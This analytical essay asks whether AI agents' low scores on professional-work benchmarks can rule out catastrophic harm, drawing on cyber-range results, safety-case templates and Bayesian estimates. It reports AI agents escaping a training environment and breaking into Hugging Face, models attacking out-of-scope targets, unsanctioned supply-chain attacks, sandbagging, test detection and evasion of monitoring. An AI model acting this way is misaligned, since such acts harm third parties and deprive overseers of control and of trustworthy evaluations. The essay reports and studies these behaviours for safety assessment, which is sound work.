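Similar incidents at OpenAI and other leading developers became public that summer. They included the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That number is the plaintiff's count, and the incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

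OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the intrusion and kept some larger runs paused until late August. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An alert only helps if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

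OpenAI then tested whether newer models would behave the same way. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the simulated systems around them, so that a model could try to break into those instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in roughly half of the tests (56% in one of OpenAI's accounts and 48% in another), while Astra never did.

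Astra is better at hacking than the other model, so a lack of skill can't explain its restraint here. Ability and behaviour have to be measured separately, and a Critical rating covers only ability. But OpenAI cautions that a perfect score on these behavioural tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

In September, another model used a mistake in the network's settings to reach the live internet during training. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models only without live internet access. To check that the barriers hold, the company has teams of its strongest models continually try to break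 out.

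## Does failing at professional work mean an agent cannot do great harm?

GPT-6 Astra fails about two thirds of the tasks in the first version of Agents' Last Exam. In OpenAI's tests, the same model broke through the defences of a widely used browser and operating system. Its failures are reassuring only to the extent that the tasks it failed resemble the work needed to cause a catastrophe. The argument from low scores depends on a close resemblance. Its first two premises are that a catastrophe caused by AI alone would take long, expert, unaided work, and that agents fail at most work of that kind.

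### Skills that an attack does not need

Much of the work that agents fail at, such as modeling a ring in 3D or animating an advertisement, has no counterpart in a cyberattack. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of such jobs. The Center for AI Safety lists 3D design, architecture, graphic design, video and audio among the index's main project types. In Agents' Last Exam, about a third of the published tasks mainly use graphical software.

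If agents failed mainly because they can't operate a design program, their scores would say very little about hacking. But Sun and colleagues found other causes when they sorted the failed runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Missing knowledge of the field | 25% |
| Stopping early or leaving out part of the work | 17% |
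| Output in the wrong format or place | 10% |
| Programming or calculation errors | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble with graphical software or a browser | 4% |

Three of these causes, which together account for 39% of the failures, have little bearing on an attack. An agent that doesn't know how radiologists work may still know a great deal about computer networks, a stolen password is useful in any file format, and an intruder rarely needs graphical software. The other 61% come from general faults that would also hinder a long attack. In one task, an agent had to settle disagreements between two readers of nine chest X-rays, but it looked closely at only a few of the images and decided the rest by rules of thumb. An agent that worked this way during an attack would sooner or later skip an important check.

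The 61% is rough, since AI models read the logs and assigned the causes, and much stronger agents have since replaced Opus 4.7. "Wrong strategy" also includes breaking the task's explicit rules, which matters to a client but may not matter to an attacker. The 4% probably understates how much graphical software matters, because when an agent avoids the program and writes a script instead, its failure can be counted under strategy or knowledge. Still, the objection from relevance removes only part of the evidence, because poor strategy and early stopping are bad for almost any long project.

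Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, but Agents' Last Exam covers only non-physical industries. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Even a perfect score on the professional benchmarks wouldn't show that an agent could make a pathogen by itself, because they leave out physical work, which may be the largest obstacle.

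### Uneven ability

GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% on Agents' Last Exam but got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Its other results also vary widely. OpenAI reports 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a biology test; 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work; and 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, a security test. The model scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, although agents' design work often disappoints the Remote Labor Index's evaluators.

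An average over many fields can hide great skill in a few of them. If each of the 55 fields in Agents' Last Exam counted equally, an agent could score about 34% by passing a third of the tasks in every field, or by passing every task in 19 fields and none in the other 36 (19 / 55 = 34.5%). An agent that solved every cybersecurity task in GDPx could be extremely dangerous, but if it failed everything in the other ten fields, it would average 9.1% (1 / 11), which is below the 12.0% that led the benchmark at launch.

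*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends reporting the spread of scores as well as the average, and weighting subjects by how often people use them or by what is at stake. If the risk is a cyberattack, weighting by stakes would make security tasks count for nearly all of the average and floor plans for almost none.

The contrast between 34% and 100% exaggerates how uneven Astra's abilities are. Astra may have memorized some of ExploitBench's flaws, and its scores of about 40% on newer flaws and on ExploitGym are much closer to its score for office work. But each percentage is a share of a different set of tasks, and being able to exploit two in five serious new browser flaws is far more dangerous than being able to complete two in five office projects.

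The best reply to the objection from uneven ability is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard to compare 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on each of 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and a single underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation they shared. The four benchmarks of paid or agentic work didn't form a group of their own. If ability is mostly one thing, a model that is weak at office work ought to be weak at hacking too.

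A correlation between benchmarks doesn't show that a model that fails at office work will also fail at hacking, because correlation ignores how high the scores are. Suppose every model scored 50 points higher on a hacking test than on an office test. The correlation would be perfect, but each model's office score would understate its hacking score by 50 points. Zhu's 12 benchmarks also include no test of offensive hacking. They cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and professional tasks.

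Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the common factor (R² = 0.505), since newer models tend to be better at everything. This is a problem for the sceptic, because a rise in office scores is then a reason to expect a rise in hacking ability as well. A low office score still leaves the level of hacking ability unknown, and someone has to test hacking to learn it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) similarly argues that tests of dangerous capabilities matter for policy even where they don't track benchmark averages.

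But the sceptic can use unevenness too. If a plan needs several skills, being excellent at one won't rescue it from being poor at another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three kinds of short hacking challenge:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

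Astra's success rate on longer attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, but its ability to stay hidden hardly changed. An attack that had to get past four evasion challenges, with an independent 52% chance at each, would succeed about 7% of the time (0.52⁴).

### One success in many tries

A client rejects a ring because the prongs are crude. An attacker doesn't care whether the code is ugly, or whether the first 50 versions crashed, provided one of them works. If an agent succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is:

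1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

This agent would have a 95% failure rate on a leaderboard. Cost might not be much of an obstacle either. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a successful break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168, so 100 attempts at that price would cost $16,800.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. In the AISI test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault stopped one further run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Two models could complete the test and one apparently couldn't, since each model would have had a mix of passes and failures if success had been largely a matter of luck. More attempts might therefore not have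 helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

A 5% success rate can mean two things. The agent may have a 5% chance on each attempt against any target, so that 100 independent attempts on one target give it about a 99% chance of getting in. Or it may always be able to break into one target in 20 and never into the others. Then 100 attempts on one randomly chosen target still give it only a 5% chance, but attacking 100 different targets gives it about a 99% chance of breaking into at least one. Repetition therefore helps a thief who will take any company's data much more than an attacker who needs to get into one particular power grid.

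Failed attempts can also alert defenders. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the agent caught and ends the campaign. With no practical limit on the number of attempts:

chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 5%, the results for up to 100 attempts are:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of success |
|---|---|
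| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |

Even a modest chance of being caught can mean that an agent that would almost certainly have succeeded will probably fail. That chance depends on the target. In July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. But OpenAI took more than a week to detect that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

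An agent can search its own copy of a program for flaws indefinitely, and defenders have nothing to notice until it uses one. The objection from repeated attempts is therefore strongest for finding flaws. It is weaker for moving through a live network, where defenders may notice failed attempts, and weaker still for developing a pathogen, where each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work and use up materials.

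### Long chains of steps

The sceptic's case is stronger if any failed step ruins the plan. A 20-step plan whose steps each work 90% of the time would then succeed only 12% of the time. Full passes are rare on tasks with many criteria for the same reason. An agent would have to succeed at each step 99.3% of the time to have an even chance of finishing a 100-step plan.

The calculation gives such a low figure because it allows no repairs. If the agent can notice a failed step and retry it once, again with a 90% chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the 20-step plan succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the agent recognises its errors and gets a chance to correct them. A failed login is easy to recognise, but a misjudgement about how a government will respond may not come to light for months.

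AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. In AISI's first published results, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it completed six of ten in a later test. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to get the first result and 98% to get the second (0.3^(1/32) and 0.6^(1/32)). With only ten attempts in each test, the improvement may be partly luck, but under those assumptions, a gain of about two percentage points per step is enough to double the success rate.

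The number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, though. Mythos Preview also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an attack of only seven steps on an industrial control system.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than The Last Ones, a weakly defended network with a route that its designers had planted. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company with three separate network areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automatic malware defences. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started without login credentials and had no planted route to follow. Their goal was a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which would give them control of that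 part of the network.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on earlier AISI ranges. AISI had expected no public model to complete the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

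So it is no longer true that agents lose their way over long stretches of expert work when that work is hacking an undefended network. We don't yet know whether they would in a defended one, because Zero Energy had no security team. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, the software lacked recent updates, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since better tools or a larger budget might have improved the results, but the findings don't set a lower limit on how well the models would do against active defenders.

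Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, makes a similar distinction. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks by themselves. But he says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they react in time.

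### What a person can add

Help from a person also changes the odds of success. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and an agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of 18 steps but only 20% of the time on each of the other two. Alone, it completes the attack about 3% of the time (0.99¹⁸ × 0.2²), and a benchmark of unaided work would measure only this rate. If a person reliably does the two hard steps, the attack succeeds about 83% of the time.

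The person using an AI agent may not need much skill. RAND, an American research institute, studied people working on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Participants had eight hours and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025, but novices and technical users, some with a background in security, still found the harder challenges very difficult. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that users without any such expertise can now solve all of them with an AI agent. The person only has to install a program and ask, whereas little more than a year earlier the work required expert knowledge.

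The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though it doesn't indicate how much the AI contributed.

The exercises are limited evidence of what the models could do in a real attack, because each exercise has a solution and nobody defends the target. RAND notes that testing only offence leaves out how AI helps defenders. AISI also didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Public models refuse many dangerous requests, but that protection may not last. Haigh expects models with freely downloadable weights to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and users can remove the safeguards from such models.

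Misuse doesn't count against the argument from low scores, because that argument concerns only catastrophes that AI causes alone. In practice, though, the two are harder to separate, because an agent might pay or deceive people into doing the steps it can't do, without their knowing what they are contributing to. The Remote Labor Index can't measure this, since it excludes work that requires contact with a client.

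### The sceptic's best case

A sceptic can accept most of these objections and still have a strong case. Breaking into a company is not a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face intrusion did only limited harm. To get from a break-in to thousands of deaths, an agent would probably have to sustain a campaign under the conditions in which agents do worst: situations it had never encountered, people trying to stop it, and often weeks of not knowing whether its last action had worked.

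*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a comparison on task length from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32. The figures come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, so the agents are now very old, and Zero Energy shows that newer ones can keep making progress for more than 40 hours. The best evidence on resistance is Irregular's evasion results, which barely changed between two generations of model. Slow feedback is a problem in biology, where Astra did not reach OpenAI's threshold on any prediction task, and in research judgement, where METR found none of the models' ideas for new AI evaluations useful.

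High hacking scores may also overstate the models' abilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that developers can optimise for any task specified precisely enough to be used in a benchmark. Exploits are especially suited to this because they are quick to check, whereas nobody can train a model on thousands of rehearsals of a pandemic or a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a test of dangerous capabilities is significant only if the tested abilities carry over to the environments, tools and permissions that the feared event would involve.

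This case is convincing for a pathogen that an AI makes and releases by itself, and for an AI system that has to survive for months in the outside world. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because resistance varies enormously between targets and many organisations are easier to break into than Zero Energy. A program that spreads by itself also needs few further decisions after a person or an AI releases it. The case is weakest inside an AI company, where an agent may already have trusted access to the systems it would need to misuse. The work there is familiar, and the agent would meet no resistance until someone noticed the misuse.

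Premise 1 therefore holds for some catastrophes but looks doubtful for others. Premise 2 is strongest where the work is physical or slow, or where someone is trying to stop it. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests of evasion, biology and research judgement. Scores for spreadsheets and floor plans add only general evidence that agents still choose bad strategies and stop too soon.

### Which scores bear on which harm

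*FUSE* (2026) points out that defining a dangerous capability requires a *threat model*, an account of who would do what to whom and by what means. Existing tests assume different threats, and *FUSE* objects that their results don't combine into a single profile. It makes more sense to assess each type of harm with its own evidence.

Two more AISI tests are relevant here. RepliBench measures skills that an AI would need to copy itself, and SandboxEscapeBench measures whether agents can break out of the sealed environments they run in. Tests of behaviour matter too. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In OpenAI's own test, the same model had ignored every tempting target. No score for professional work would have predicted either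 result.

| Type of harm | How strongly professional-work scores bear on it | More direct evidence | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack by AI alone | Weakly: most tasks need other skills, though poor strategy would hurt an attack too | Strong: exploit tests, long attack scenarios, Zero Energy | Defenders who respond, and the step from a break-in to mass harm |
| Biological weapon made by AI alone | Weakly: they leave out laboratory work | Moderate: biological prediction tasks | Physical production and release |
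| Self-sustaining, self-copying AI | Moderately: it would need money and months of reliable work | Moderate: evasion tests, RepliBench, METR's assessments | Survival against people trying to shut it down |
| Automated AI research | Strongly for research and engineering tasks, weakly for the rest | Strong: METR's open-ended research tasks, OpenAI's rating for self-improvement | Whether automating parts of research speeds up the whole |
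| Loss of control inside an AI company | Weakly: access and trust matter more than broad skill | Moderate: SandboxEscapeBench, monitoring tests, simulations of unsanctioned attacks | Whether models behave the same way outside a test |
| Misuse by a person | Very weakly: the person supplies the missing steps | Moderate: RAND's study for hacking, laboratory troubleshooting questions for biology | How much people achieve with AI against real defences or in a real laboratory |

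## When can a low score rule a danger out?

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was too weak to cause a catastrophe even if nobody supervised it. Calling it safe for that reason is an *inability argument*, which relies on tests showing that a system can't do the harm in question. The argument from low scores has the same form, but its evidence comes from tests of professional work, and today's agents are far more capable than GPT-2.

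Safety engineers have worked out what such an argument needs. In several industries, a company must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied it to AI. They describe four reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond, each of which stands for a type of argument about AI:

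- Inability: the robber is an infant.
- Control: the robber is in jail.
- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal.
- Deference: the head of the security service says the diamond is secure.

An argument that an AI system is incapable of causing harm has to hold without any safeguards, just as an infant can't steal a diamond even if the door is open. For example, it has to hold even if the system ran on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.

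### The five conditions

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for hacking in detail. Their template and the general account by Clymer and colleagues give five main conditions:

1. **A threat model.** The developer lists the ways the system could cause the harm. Each entry in the hacking template has an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person without hacking expertise who uses AI to find flaws in vital infrastructure.
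2. **Tasks easier than the real harm.** A system that can't do the test tasks must also be unable to do the harm. Testers start with the least demanding dangerous scenarios, because a system that fails those will very probably fail harder ones.
3. **Strong elicitation.** Testers give the model good tools and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on examples of people doing the tasks. They also look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly.
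4. **A margin below the threshold.** The system should be far from the dangerous level, so that a better harness or a flaw in the test would not be enough to make it dangerous.
5. **An expiry date.** The argument covers a fixed period, after which the developer has to test again.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect inability arguments. A direct argument relies on tests of the dangerous action itself, or a safe imitation of it. An indirect argument relies on tests of some other skill that the action supposedly requires. The argument from low scores is indirect, because it assumes that a catastrophe would require the same abilities as long professional work. If that assumption is wrong, the scores can't support the conclusion, even if they are accurate.

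Google DeepMind argued that an AI system could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause the damage. These accidents show that a plausible list of required skills can be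 wrong, but neither came close to killing thousands of people, so they don't show that an AI system could cause a catastrophe this way.

### Do the work benchmarks meet the conditions?

Neither Agents' Last Exam nor the Remote Labor Index fully meets any of the five conditions, though the Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to meeting the one on elicitation. Their designers built them to measure work, so this isn't a criticism.

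Neither benchmark is based on a threat model. Their designers chose tasks to represent paid work, without asking what an attacker or a runaway AI system would have to do.

GPT-6 Astra fails most of the tasks on both benchmarks but can break into hardened software, so the benchmarks clearly don't meet the second condition, that the tasks be easier than causing the harm.

Benchmark designers also favour hard tasks, but an argument that a system can't do something needs easy ones, because failing an easy task is much stronger evidence of weakness. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks their system does badly on. Using a benchmark of hard tasks as evidence of safety has the same effect, even if its designers had no such motive. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, where failure would be most informative, the best agents already pass more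 than half of the tasks.

Automated AI research is a partial exception, because it would require a lot of ordinary engineering. But the right evidence would be a score for engineering tasks alone, rather than an average that includes tasks such as transcribing music.

Work benchmarks and inability tests have conflicting aims for elicitation. Agents' Last Exam keeps most of its tasks private so that models can't train on them, whereas an inability test should give the model practice and see whether it still fails. The Remote Labor Index's newer set-up elicits performance well for a work benchmark, but it limits what each agent can spend, and AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable agents appear.

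The fourth condition requires a threshold, and no score on either benchmark marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. As a rough guide, Clymer and colleagues expect that AI able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money to survive and copy itself on the internet. The Remote Labor Index's top score of 41.3% can't be compared directly with that half, because the benchmark's 240 freelance projects are a small and unusual sample of cognitive work. Still, it was much easier to argue for a wide margin when the top score was 2.5%, at least for dangers that depend on broad automation.

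Low scores go out of date quickly, but neither leaderboard lists an expiry date for them. METR's six-month assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one. Barrett and colleagues think a developer should also state what new observation would invalidate the argument. They point out that the argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to build because they also make products more useful. The problem is greater for professional work, which AI companies openly compete to automate.

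### A worked example

Even when a low score can't rule out a danger, it can still be evidence that the danger is less likely. How much less likely depends on how often a dangerous model would also score low. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. On a general test of professional work, 60% of the dangerous models and 95% of the harmless ones score low. On a targeted test of the dangerous ability, only 5% of the dangerous models and 95% of the harmless ones score low.

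| | General work test | Targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that score low | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Harmless models that score low | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous | 60 / 915 = 6.6% | 5 / 860 = 0.6% |

This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is:

chance after a low score = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × h)

Here p is the chance, before testing, that the model is dangerous, m is the share of dangerous models that score low (the miss rate), and h is the share of harmless models that score low.

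A low score on the general test reduces the chance that a model is dangerous by only about a third, from 10% to 6.6%. A low score on the targeted test reduces it to about 0.6%. The whole difference comes from the miss rate, the share of dangerous models that score low, which is 60% on the general test and 5% on the targeted one. The share of harmless models that score low matters much less. If it were 80% on the general test instead of 95%, the chance would fall to 7.7% instead of 6.6%.

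The general test's miss rate is high because most of its tasks measure something else. GPT-6 Astra is one real case, but we can't tell from a single model how common such cases are.

The starting chance matters too. If it were 50%, a low score would lower it to 39% on the general test and 5% on the targeted one. A low score should therefore be less reassuring to someone who already has strong reasons to worry about the model.

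Sandbagging and weak elicitation raise the miss rate. If one dangerous model in five hid its ability from the targeted test, the miss rate would rise from 5% to 24% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), and the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous would be 2.7%. A second test of the same kind would not help much, because a model that hid its ability from the first would probably hide it from the second. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists this weakness in an argument adapted from DeepMind's, where two claims rest on the same testing method.

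Barrett and colleagues assessed DeepMind's evidence in a similar way, asking whether the results would be more likely if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. They chose not to publish numbers because the estimates would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. A miss rate as low as 5% may therefore be optimistic, even for a targeted test.

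### Where developers stopped relying on inability

AISI wrote in 2024 that arguments based on capability tests sufficed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that anyone who uses such tests to show that a system is safe is making an inability argument, even if they don't say so, and that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability at first and eventually have to argue that dangerous abilities would not be used to cause unacceptable harm.

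That shift began in biology. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold, or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need these protections, but in May 2025 it could not yet say the same of Claude Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 with filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and put in place more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

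OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a command line. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it High in biology as a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the model got four of ten questions right on a test of advanced biology, compared with 1.5 for the earlier o3. Ten questions are too few to be strong evidence of either danger or safety. Neither company concluded that its model was dangerous, but both stopped relying on the claim that it was safe without extra protection.

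By 2026, safeguards had become the main argument for a model's safety in the areas where models were strongest. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that, without safeguards, people could use the model's hacking abilities to cause serious damage. Anthropic therefore couldn't also argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

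Developers can still argue that a model isn't capable enough to reach higher danger thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treats their shared underlying model as able to help people make known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic still argues that the model isn't capable enough to help make new ones, but automated tests no longer provide most of the support for that argument. The model scored above Anthropic's bar of 0.80 on two long virology tasks (0.81 and 0.87). In predicting how RNA sequences function, it beat the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people.

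Anthropic's conclusion instead rests heavily on expert judgement. Specialists who worked with the model found that it rarely had original ideas, made overly optimistic plans and produced errors that only an expert would catch. Similar weaknesses make agents fail at professional work, and here they do bear on the danger, because the threshold concerns whether AI can replace a rare specialist. But only a few experts gave their judgement, and they don't always agree. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four.

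The evidence on automated AI research has changed in a similar way. Recent models beat the best human results on many of Anthropic's older research tests, so the company no longer gives those tests much weight. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, and on whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* disputes the finding that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still below this threshold. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to three times. That estimate was for a somewhat stronger internal model, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, but it leaves almost no margin below a doubling.

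For misaligned AI, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines a claim about inability, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, with claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if something went wrong. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Test results may also be getting harder to trust. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested.

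*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* argues that there is a strong case for dropping the inability part of the argument it examines, because the safeguards provide most of the support. Dropping inability entirely would be difficult, though. AISI expects arguments from safeguards to usually still depend on some claim about what the system can't do. For instance, a monitor protects people only if the model can't evade it, and someone has to test that.

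### Is this an impossible standard?

A sceptic can object that nobody could meet these conditions. No set of tests can cover every way of causing harm, and a better harness might always have brought out more ability. If low scores count as evidence of safety only after someone proves that a model can't be dangerous, people worried about the model win the argument by default. Goemans and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say the core challenge for AI safety cases may be uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete.

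Safety cases require an acceptably low risk, not proof. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the period of use, with stricter limits for worse outcomes. A model's inability doesn't have to keep the risk that low by itself, because safeguards also reduce it. Suppose, pessimistically, that a model with the dangerous ability would certainly cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and that safeguards would stop it nine times in ten. After a low score on the targeted test, the remaining risk would be about 0.06% (0.6% × 0.1), which is under the 0.1% limit. After a low score on the general work test, it would be about 0.7%, well over the limit.

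When a developer can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the consequences are also milder than the objection suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, but still sold them with extra safeguards. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. Filters used as safeguards also block harmless requests. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

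The weak point in the reply is that nobody can calculate the real risk with anything like this precision. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit for that reason. Someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and at present that is mostly the company that wants to release the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for new biological weapons, but complains that the company hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators also commission a *risk case*, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, and weigh it against the developer's safety case before deciding.

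## What do the scores say about how soon danger could come?

An inability argument needs an estimate of how long the inability will last. In the argument from low scores, that estimate is premise 3, that agents will keep failing at most long, expert work for some years. Recent results give this premise little support. For instance, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Even if scores for office and freelance work stopped rising, a catastrophe could still be close, because the route to it that worries many researchers depends on one kind of work, AI research.

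### How AI could speed up its own development

Much AI research is the laborious work of adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing the results. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes how Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the nonprofit Forethought Research, thinks automation could change this. Fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest advances today. An AI system as good as they are could run as thousands or millions of copies, and each generation could design a better one. Researchers call this process *recursive self-improvement*, and the runaway progress it might cause an *intelligence explosion*. One study based on interviews with AI researchers estimated that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson's estimates include a thousandfold increase in capabilities within a year.

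The worry is that dangerous abilities would arrive before people had time to test for them, build defences or pass laws.

An agent could do AI research without being able to design rings or animate advertisements. A company could automate its AI research with a model that still failed at most office work, then use the better models that research produced to do the office work too. Scores for professional work could therefore stay low until shortly before they rose in every field, so they might give very little warning.

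The main reason for doubt is that research has many steps, and the slowest ones limit the whole. If AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

If AI does 80% of the work of research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go five times as fast. The tenfold speed-up that METR treats as dangerous would require AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work, so an agent's weak points matter a great deal.

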